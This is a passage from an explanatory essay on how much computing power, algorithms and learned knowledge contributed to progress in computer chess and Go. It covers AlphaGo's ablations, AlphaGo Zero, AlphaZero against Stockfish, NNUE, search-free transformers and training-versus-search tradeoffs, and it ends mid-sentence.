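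In Go, R² is much lower than the share of progress attributed to computing power. From 104 observations of Go programs, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, nearly the same slope as in chess, but an R² of only 0.49. Computing power in Go grew about tenfold every three and a half years after 1990, which at that slope gives about 71 points a year, or 85 per cent of the average gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s. The same calculation for chess gives 34 of 37.6 points a year, or 90 per cent. Both percentages have the same flaw as the R² figures, because the slope may include gains from software. Go's R² is lower mainly because its programs are scattered more widely around the line, with a typical error of 396 points compared with 180 in chess.

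Two rising trends can produce a spurious correlation, so in a supplement Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis with first differences, comparing the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. This removes any steady trend the two share. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power fell only from 246 to 209 points, so computing power clearly mattered there beyond the general trend. In chess, it fell from 242 to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and the R² fell from 0.88 to 0.03.

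It would be wrong to replace 242 with 93. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test only detects an immediate effect, whereas programmers may take years to make full use of new hardware. Differencing also magnifies errors in the ratings. Oddly, the chess version uses 82 observations, though the original line used 31. Its typical error is 1,766 points, more than half the range of the ratings. Whatever the cause, the chess data give hardly any independent evidence about the size of the effect.

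The chess regression's measure of hardware, positions searched per second, also partly reflects software. On the same computer, a faster move generator increases this number and a slow evaluation term reduces it. In the fitted line, the first change appears as more computing power and the second as less.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading mainly by citing experiments in which engineers changed only the computing power, and the large sums people were willing to spend on it. The self-play matches are such experiments. They show that speed makes a chess program stronger, but not that it caused all the improvement along the line. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its abstract, and attributes half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This broader claim covers two of Christiano's three factors. It also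 no longer conflicts with Hippke's finding, which Thompson and colleagues cite, that a modern program could play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC.

Separating hardware from ideas requires cases where one changed without the other. Rating lists with fixed hardware provide some, and swaps provide more. But a swap controls only for the computer that plays the games, and the computers used to develop the programs may also differ. Christiano noted that chess programmers get some of their knowledge by having large computers play huge numbers of games or solve endgames completely. He wanted to exclude any such knowledge that would have been too expensive to compute in the old program's time, because including it would overstate what human researchers had achieved. A commenter on his post raised a similar objection about Go, where the strongest programs rely on neural networks that nobody could have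 trained on the home computers of twenty years earlier. A swap would count all the gains from that training as software progress.

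## Go: what AlphaGo lost when parts of it were removed

Swapping programs between computers shows how much of a gain came from software, but not which part of the software produced it. Researchers test that with ablation, which means removing one part at a time and measuring how much weaker the program becomes. The AlphaGo team published ratings from such tests, and people drew opposite conclusions from them about why the program had won.

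### Why the chess recipe failed in Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The first player has 361 choices and the second has 360, so there are 129,960 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 400 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess.

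Alpha-beta pruning cannot make up for this. A perfectly ordered eight-ply search scores about 3 million end positions in chess and 7.8 billion in Go. Each extra ply in Go multiplies the work by about 16 (the square root of 250), so a computer twice as fast searches only a quarter of a ply deeper.

The evaluation function was probably the greater obstacle. A chess program can get a useful score by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on fights elsewhere on the board. GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006, was rated 431 in DeepMind's tests, while Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908 on the same scale. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, so playing Go at a professional level did not require evaluating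 more positions than chess machines could.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can also judge a position by running many playouts and counting how often each side wins. A playout is a sample game in which both sides make quick, partly random moves. The program needs only the rules to score a finished game. In an even position, the estimated winning chance has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and 0.5 points after 10,000.

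Playouts alone reached only a weak amateur level in Go, partly because they simulate careless opponents. Suppose a move wins unless the opponent finds the single correct reply out of 200. Random playouts will rarely include that reply, so the move looks excellent, and running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how well it does against random play.

Rémi Coulom's 2006 paper on Monte Carlo tree search dealt with this by building a tree out of the results. Each simulation has four steps:

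1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it may add a new position there.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of that position, originally with a playout.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every move on the path.

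If the opponent has a good reply to a move, that reply soon has a good average, so later simulations choose it more often and the average for the original move falls. With enough simulations, the search converges on the best move, a result that Silver and colleagues credit to work by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, also from 2006.

AlphaGo's selection rule picks the move with the highest value of

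Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and P is its prior, an estimate made in advance of how likely a strong player would be to choose it. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the program explores. This invented position has three legal moves and 100 simulations behind it:

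| Move | Visits | Average result | Prior | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +0.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| B | 29 | +0.10 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has done better, because B has had few visits relative to its prior. If the result leaves B's average at 0.10, B's total drops below A's and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, a rule less sensitive to a few outliers than choosing the move with the highest average.

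Monte Carlo tree search is therefore selective, like Shannon's Type B strategy, but it does not have to discard moves in advance. A move with a low prior gets few visits at first and more if those visits give good results.

By 2015 the best commercial Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached sixth amateur dan (master rank) on KGS, an online Go server. Their ratings in DeepMind's tests were 1,929 and 1,888, about 1,500 points above GnuGo. Tree search was not the only source of their strength, because the strongest of these programs also guided the search with rules trained to predict expert players' moves.

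### AlphaGo's two networks and its playouts

AlphaGo kept the four steps but changed where the priors and evaluations came from. Its policy network, a 13-layer neural network, supplied the priors. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4 per cent.

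The team also trained a copy of this network to win games against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original more than 80 per cent of the time, but AlphaGo played worse when the copy supplied its priors. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained only to win concentrates on a single best one, which leaves the search fewer alternatives to explore.

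The stronger copy was still useful for training the value network, which, like an evaluation function, estimates the winner from a position. When the team trained this network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the stronger copy played against itself, and the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. One evaluation by the finished network was almost as accurate as a set of playouts by the strong policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

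AlphaGo's own playouts used a much simpler rule based on small patterns of stones. It matched the human move only 24.2 per cent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one playout.

The old conflict between knowledge and speed also affected AlphaGo. DeepMind gave the policy network more filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) and averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, the modified network beat the match version's network in 69 per cent of games. Inside AlphaGo, with equal time, it won 5 per cent, because each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds instead of 4.8. DeepMind ran its main ablations at equal time, so they measure a part's net effect, including any search lost to the time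 it takes.

### The ratings after each removal

For the main ablation, the team ran seven versions of AlphaGo on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, allowing 5 seconds a move.

| Parts in use | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
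| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Playouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 Elo points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The sum of these losses, 2,000, is not meaningful because how much each part added depended on which other parts were present. The policy network added 522 points when the program had only the value network, 959 when it had only playouts, and 813 when it had both.

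Removing the two networks one at a time lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 and 474 points, a total of 1,287, but removing both lowered it by 1,433. Each network partly makes up for the loss of the other, so removing only one understates how much the program relies on the pair.

Separate losses can also add up to more than the joint loss. Removing the policy network alone lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, and removing the playouts alone lowered it by 713, for a total of 1,526. Removing both lowered it by only 1,235. The playouts added 713 points when the policy network was there and 422 when it was not. Part of their value existed only in combination, and the separate removals counted that part twice. The policy network probably sent the search to more relevant positions, where a playout's result mattered more. Separate losses add up to the joint loss only when each part contributes the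 same amount whichever other parts are present. Castor, the invented chess program, also failed to meet this condition.

The Shapley rule, which averages each network's contribution over the orders in which the two can be added, assigns 886 of the 1,433 points to the policy network and 547 to the value network. These figures reasonably summarize the two networks' shares, as long as the playouts stay in the program.

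These figures also depend on what replaced the missing parts. Without its policy network, AlphaGo took its priors from a simple pattern-based rule. More important, the version with only playouts was a poor substitute for a Go program designed without neural networks. Its playout rule contained less hand-written knowledge than those of rival programs, because AlphaGo relied on its networks instead. Crazy Stone, which had no GPUs and fewer CPUs, was 472 points stronger than that version. The full single-machine AlphaGo was therefore 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone, compared with 1,433 points stronger than the playouts-only version. A program with a part removed is usually weaker than the one its developers would have built if they had never had that part.

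Ratings from a pool of opponents can also mispredict results between two particular players. The version with the policy network and playouts was rated 239 points above the one with both networks and no playouts, which predicts a score of 80 per cent. It scored 61 per cent when the two met, equivalent to a lead of 78 points. The link to human ratings is weaker still, because it consists of ten games between AlphaGo and Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games and three of the five faster informal ones.

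### One machine, many machines and the trend

In a separate study, the team varied the hardware and left the program alone. A distributed version shared the search among many computers.

| | GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| One machine | 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
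| Distributed | 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version with 8. It also had 25 times as many CPUs, and its rating was 250 Elo points higher, a gain of 56 points for each doubling of the GPUs. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, concluded from DeepMind's hardware results that exponential growth in hardware gives roughly linear growth in Elo, or less, and that doing better would also take new algorithms.

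The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people had overestimated how big an advance AlphaGo was. The results that had impressed people compared it with programs running on much smaller computers. With one GPU, he wrote, it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He added that other programs were already improving with neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had reached 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen was briefly ranked around 7 dan in January 2016.

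The one-GPU version is a poor baseline, however. It was 252 points above Crazy Stone, about one amateur dan, but a second GPU added 557 points, and no later doubling added nearly as much. With 40 search threads sharing a single GPU, the program probably couldn't get network evaluations fast enough. It was even slightly weaker than a version with one thread and eight GPUs. With two GPUs, on a machine that many laboratories could have afforded, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 809 points. So Brundage was right that the cluster inflated the headline gap, but most of the gap remains without the cluster.

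His other adjustments are harder to check. DeepMind had a large set of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs had, and an ablation can't measure what the size of the team contributed. The tests also left out the hardware used for training. The team reported that training on 50 GPUs took about three weeks for the policy network, a day for the self-play stage and a week for the value network, or roughly 1,450 GPU-days in total.

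Brundage cited Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated computer Go progress and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have arrived a few years earlier than previous results suggested. But those results came from small teams with little hardware and data, and he found it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend adjusted for team size, hardware and data. Nobody had carefully modeled such a trend. His analysis therefore leaves open whether AlphaGo was a break in the trend.

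He also extrapolated the trend of Elo against GPUs to a search of five minutes a move, and found that more computing time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee Sedol's level, near 3,500. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016, but the match did not test this projection, because by then the team had also enlarged both networks and improved the value network's training.

### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. It had one network instead of two, which gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. It used no playouts, and its only input was the positions of the stones and the recent history of the board.

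It began with random parameters and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations of tree search for each move. Because the search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, the team trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who won the game. They did this by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v is the predicted one, π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move (the sum runs over all moves), and p is the network's probability for it. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. A better network then made the next search stronger, and the search gave the network better moves to imitate.

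After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The ratings in the last two rows below come from a larger network trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Version | Used human games | Hardware for playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
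| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | – | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs. Search added 2,130 Elo points, more than the 1,373 it had added to the first AlphaGo's policy network. At least at this level, a stronger network had not made search less useful.

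The 2,130 points do not isolate the effect of search, though. Without search, the program played the network's most probable move and ignored its estimate of the winner, so the test removed both search and that estimate. The figure also leaves out what search contributed during training, because the 3,055 points that the network kept on its own came largely from imitating searches in millions of earlier games.

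To measure the value of human games, the team trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. It was stronger than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master had the same network design, training method and tree search as Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-written features and the playouts. Zero was 327 points stronger and won their match 89–11. The 327-point gap reflects every difference between the two programs, not only the use of human games.

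Changes in architecture added much more than the 327 points. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games, with old or new layer designs and with the two tasks in separate networks or in one. The new layers, residual blocks that let a signal skip past layers, added over 600 points, and merging the networks added about 600 more. These gains are also better measured, because the data and the search stayed fixed.

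### Deep learning, tree search or Google's computers

These numbers support both popular explanations of AlphaGo's strength, deep learning and tree search. Removing both networks from the first AlphaGo lowered its rating by 1,433 points, and running the policy network without tree search lowered it by 1,373. The two losses are nearly equal because the program needed the networks and the search together, as Deep Blue had needed its chips and its evaluation function. The losses overlap, so they cannot be shares of one total.

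Brundage was wrong to write that AlphaGo, even without tree search, had outperformed every existing program that used it. In DeepMind's tables, the policy network alone is rated 412 points below Crazy Stone and won 8 per cent of their games. It did win all of a small number of games against Zen, and the version improved by self-play won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a weaker program. The network chose moves remarkably well for a program that looked no moves ahead, but it was not the state of the art.

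AlphaGo Zero is an obvious problem for the case for compute, because it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, emphasised this fall in playing hardware and credited the algorithm with most of the gain in power and efficiency. They were describing their own invention, but the result is hard to explain any other way if one considers only the hardware used in play.

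AlphaGo Zero did much of its computing earlier, during training. The three-day run generated 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasted 150 moves, that makes some 290 million seconds, or nine years, of search, which would take about 1,100 machines to finish in three days. This estimate assumes that each search had a whole machine to itself, so it could be well off, but AlphaGo Zero clearly needed more computing than its four TPUs suggest. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the training compute of leading AI systems had grown 300,000 times since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. Playing strength doesn't depend on training compute alone, however. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess, reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the training compute.

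Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. Since the earlier version of AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, each position must have received on the order of ten million times as much computation. AlphaGo used its hardware mainly to judge positions well, whereas Deep Blue examined many more of them. Because AlphaGo's computing power went mainly into applying learned knowledge, the two are not competing explanations for its strength.

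### How much was built in

The claim that AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" also needs qualifying. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues listed what they had supplied: the complete rules, which the search uses to simulate moves; a scoring method that works on any finished board; a network shaped to fit a 19 by 19 grid; and the fact that rotating, reflecting or swapping the colors of a position does not change the game. They did not count tree search as knowledge of Go, since it works for other games, but it was still a procedure that people had designed rather than one the network had learned.

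The first AlphaGo's policy network received 48 layers of input, including hand-made facts such as how many empty points bordered a group of stones and whether a ladder, a type of chasing capture, would work. When the input was reduced to the stones and the time since each had been played, AlphaGo won 34 per cent of its games against the standard version, a loss of about 115 Elo points. Hand-written Go knowledge therefore contributed something, but little compared with the networks.

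By contrast, no test removed the rules or the tree search during training. Switching search off during play lowered the rating by 2,130 points, which suggests that this designed part of the system mattered greatly. AlphaGo Zero started with almost no knowledge of how to play Go well but with a carefully designed way of acquiring it, so people who call it a blank slate and people who stress its built-in structure are partly talking about different things.

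### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson thought a system's architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and the many specialised components that companies across the economy would produce.

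In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. He argued that the program had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design and without a market of specialised suppliers. Computer Go had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving itself. He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go, as a closed system, allows a program to learn by playing itself.

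DeepMind's figures support Yudkowsky on architecture, which was worth about 1,200 Elo points on identical data. They give less support to the claim about discarded knowledge. Master, which still used human games and features, was already 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which used neither, was only 327 points stronger than Master. This shows that human knowledge wasn't necessary, but it had not been the main thing holding AlphaGo back. The three days of training that Yudkowsky compared with centuries of human play used nine years of machine time, which is still short by comparison.

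Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple general tools. Sorting methods and linear regression are also simple and also beat people at narrow tasks. Most real problems, he argued, require complicated combinations of such tools, and in those systems the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, and one narrow system that happened to rely mainly on a single tool was weak evidence about systems as broad as the economy. He would look instead at how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be.

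The ablations cannot settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because they measure only which parts of a Go program matter for playing Go. They do weaken the idea of a single tool. AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network, a tree search method from 2006 and a rule for training the network on the search's results, and its rating fell by more than 2,000 Elo points without the search. The combination supports Yudkowsky's view of Go if it counts as one simple method. If its parts are counted separately, it is a small example of the combining that Hanson described, though with far fewer parts than he expected in broad systems.

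## Knowledge learned from computation: neural evaluation and chess without search

In late 2017 DeepMind applied the method behind AlphaGo Zero to chess, where hand-written knowledge had the longest history. The new program, AlphaZero, also played Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its chess opponent was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship with alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of chess but no advice about good play, and it learned everything else through computation before the match.

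### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, running 800 simulations before each move. By the team's measurements, it overtook Stockfish after four hours.

AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, according to ChessBase's *The future is here*. That score of 64 per cent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, or 875 times as many.

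Silver and colleagues thought the network made up for the difference by directing the search to the most promising lines, as Shannon had wanted. They also suggested that Monte Carlo tree search might suit a neural network better than alpha-beta does. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and alpha-beta's minimax passes the largest errors up to the root, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel. They concluded that the match cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess.

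### The complaint about conditions

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said the result was not particularly meaningful, in a statement that Pineta copied to a chess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. He objected to the fixed limit of one minute a move because it made useless the developers' extensive work on deciding when Stockfish should spend extra time. He added that the version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. Stockfish also had only 1 GB of memory for its transposition table. At 70 million positions a second, it searched 4.2 billion positions a move, which left about a quarter of a byte for each.

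The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, saying in Chess.com's *AlphaZero Chess* that AlphaZero was basically using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was wrong about the match, in which Stockfish had 64 threads and AlphaZero had one machine with four TPUs, but closer to the truth about training, when 5,000 TPUs generated the games.

DeepMind changed most of these conditions for a second match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine championship. Stockfish also had 32 GB of memory and endgame tables, according to Pete (2018) in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

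| | 2017 match | 2018 publication |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |
| Positions a second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions a second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

The lead fell by about half. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95 per cent ranges, roughly 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second, do not overlap. The conditions of the first match probably favored AlphaZero, but slower games also produce more draws, which reduce the measured gap between any two strong programs.

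AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish from January 2018 and another with a strong opening book. The book seemed to help, as Stockfish won a substantial number of games with White. AlphaZero lost some of those games because DeepMind had it vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games.

In further matches, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's 52-point lead was therefore equivalent to between 3.3 and 4.9 doublings of its own thinking time, or 11 to 16 points a doubling, far less than the 36 that Rebel gained from faster hardware.

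The two programs ran on unequal hardware in these matches, and no test could have equalized it neutrally. Stockfish cannot use TPUs, and DeepMind designed AlphaZero for them. If the programs had searched the same number of positions, AlphaZero would have had far more computation, much as Deep Blue's chip did against PC programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe one of its TPUs as similar in speed to an ordinary high-end graphics card, so its playing hardware was not exotic.

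The larger inequality in computing came before the match, when AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours. A three-hour game on four TPUs uses about 13 chip-hours, so generating the training games took as much computing as playing about 3,500 match games. Stockfish's developers also used many computers to test their changes, but the knowledge in its evaluation function had come largely from people.

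### A small network inside Stockfish

Alpha-beta search needs an evaluation function that can score tens of millions of positions a second, and a network like AlphaZero's is about a thousand times too slow. In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a much smaller kind of network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers had first used in shogi.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the method relies on positions changing little from one move to the next. In simplified form, the network's input is a list of which piece stands on which square, and its first layer adds up one column of numbers for each piece. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the column for the knight on its old square and adds the one for its new square. With 30 pieces on the board, it processes two columns instead of 30. The remaining layers are small enough to compute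 quickly on an ordinary processor.

The developers trained the network on millions of positions, using the scores Stockfish had given them after a search of moderate depth. The network thus learned to immediately give a score that had previously required a search. Those searches used the hand-written evaluation function, so some human chess knowledge also passed into the network.

The network made Stockfish more than 80 Elo points stronger in a test of 60,000 fast games. With so many games, chance could account for only a few of those points. The test is one of the cleanest in the dispute because the search and the hardware stayed the same while the evaluation function changed.

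The gain also already includes the effect of slower search. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version searched about half as fast. If doubling the speed was worth 79 points, as in Houdini's last match, the network would have added about 160 points had both versions searched the same number of positions. Earlier programmers had often rejected this kind of knowledge as too slow, but here it was good enough to justify the extra time.

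At first, hand-written knowledge was still useful because it was faster. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. In a match of fast games, the changed version won 560, lost 400 and drew 2,208, a gain of about 18 rating points. In slower games it gained about 11.

Stockfish 12 was the first official release with the network. Its developers said that it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. (A game pair is two games from the same opening with colors reversed.) This result weakens DeepMind's explanation of why AlphaZero needed Monte Carlo tree search. Before 2020, alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with faster, hand-written ones. NNUE made the network fast enough and kept alpha-beta, so speed had probably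 been a greater obstacle than the errors that minimax passes on.

The two lines of development merged further in 2021 with Stockfish 14. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, billions of the positions used to train its network came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that volunteers built on AlphaZero's principles. Stockfish was by then being trained on a rival program's searches as well as its own.

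In the summer of 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation function. The note accompanying the change, in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, calls the function probably the best of its class but "unimportant for the engine's strength". It made up about a quarter of the program's code, and the program used it only when a large material advantage had nearly decided the game. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, has a second, smaller network for such positions.

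A forum copy of the project's documentation, Lichess' *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network. That gap includes more than the difference between human and learned knowledge, because the developers froze the old function in 2020 and spent the next three years improving only the network. The 80-point gap from 2020 was measured when the old function was still up to date, but the network was new.

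Stockfish, the leading engine in 2026, still searches enormous numbers of positions. Its developers say that version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17, searches over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful computers and "continues to dominate" engine tournaments. These are the project's own claims, but *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also calls Stockfish 17 the strongest engine. People no longer write the evaluation function, but they still choose some of its inputs, and version 18 adds new ones about threats between pieces.

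### Chess without search

If a network can store the results of searches, a large enough one might play well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games between people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. Producing these 15.3 billion labels, at 50 milliseconds each, took the equivalent of about 8,864 days, or 24 years, on one processor.

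They then trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the labels. The largest had 270 million parameters. To play, it estimates the winning chances after each legal move and picks the move with the best estimate, without searching the opponent's replies.

Memory alone cannot explain how well it played. Only 1.33 per cent of the team's test puzzles began from a position in the training data, and the model solved 95.4 per cent of them. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs there, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament, in which these were some of the ratings:

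| Player | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | None | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | None | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | None | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |
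| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 |

The model was 412 Elo points weaker than the engine that had taught it, so it would be expected to score about 8.5 per cent against it. Doubling the model from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap.

They offer three possible reasons for the difference between the two Lichess ratings. People often resign lost positions that a program would play on. Few people play against programs, so the two rating pools may not match. Programs may also punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The claim of grandmaster strength therefore holds only against people. The model also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions, where it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When it gave each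 of its five best moves a winning chance above 99 per cent, the team checked this with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice.

The main objection is that a searching engine produced the labels, so the experiment moved search from the game into the training data. Ruoss and colleagues themselves describe their method as distillation, training one system to imitate another. The word "amortized" in their paper's new title means that they ran the search in advance and spread its computation over later moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, likewise describes the project as distilling a search-based algorithm.

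The objection is right about where the knowledge came from, but a program can still play strong chess without searching during the game. The objection also applies well beyond this experiment, because AlphaZero's network learned to imitate tree searches and Stockfish's learned from alpha-beta. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a Leela network that learned from self-play with tree search and plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, BT4 owes a great deal of its strength without search to the searches used in training.

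Play still takes a lot of computation after the search moves into training. The 270-million-parameter model has to judge about 30 legal moves before each turn, and Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow for computer tournaments that limit computation. Search during play also improved every network in their table that they tested with it. Running 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's.

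### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search during play can make up for less training. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are simple, and the difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play each other.

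Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program approached perfect play. Jones then varied the size of the search during play from 1 position to 512. On the 9 by 9 board, a program with ten times as much training compute needed about a fifteenth as much test-time compute to reach the same rating. Conversely, a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 15 times as much search to replace. For a cut by any other factor k, the search has to grow by

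k^1.18

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Halving the training compute therefore requires about 2.3 times as much search.

Suppose that a Hex program takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train and one GPU-second to choose a move. By Jones's rate, a version with 100 GPU-hours of training would need 15 seconds a move to play as well, and one with 10 GPU-hours would need 225. The best choice depends on how many moves the program will play:

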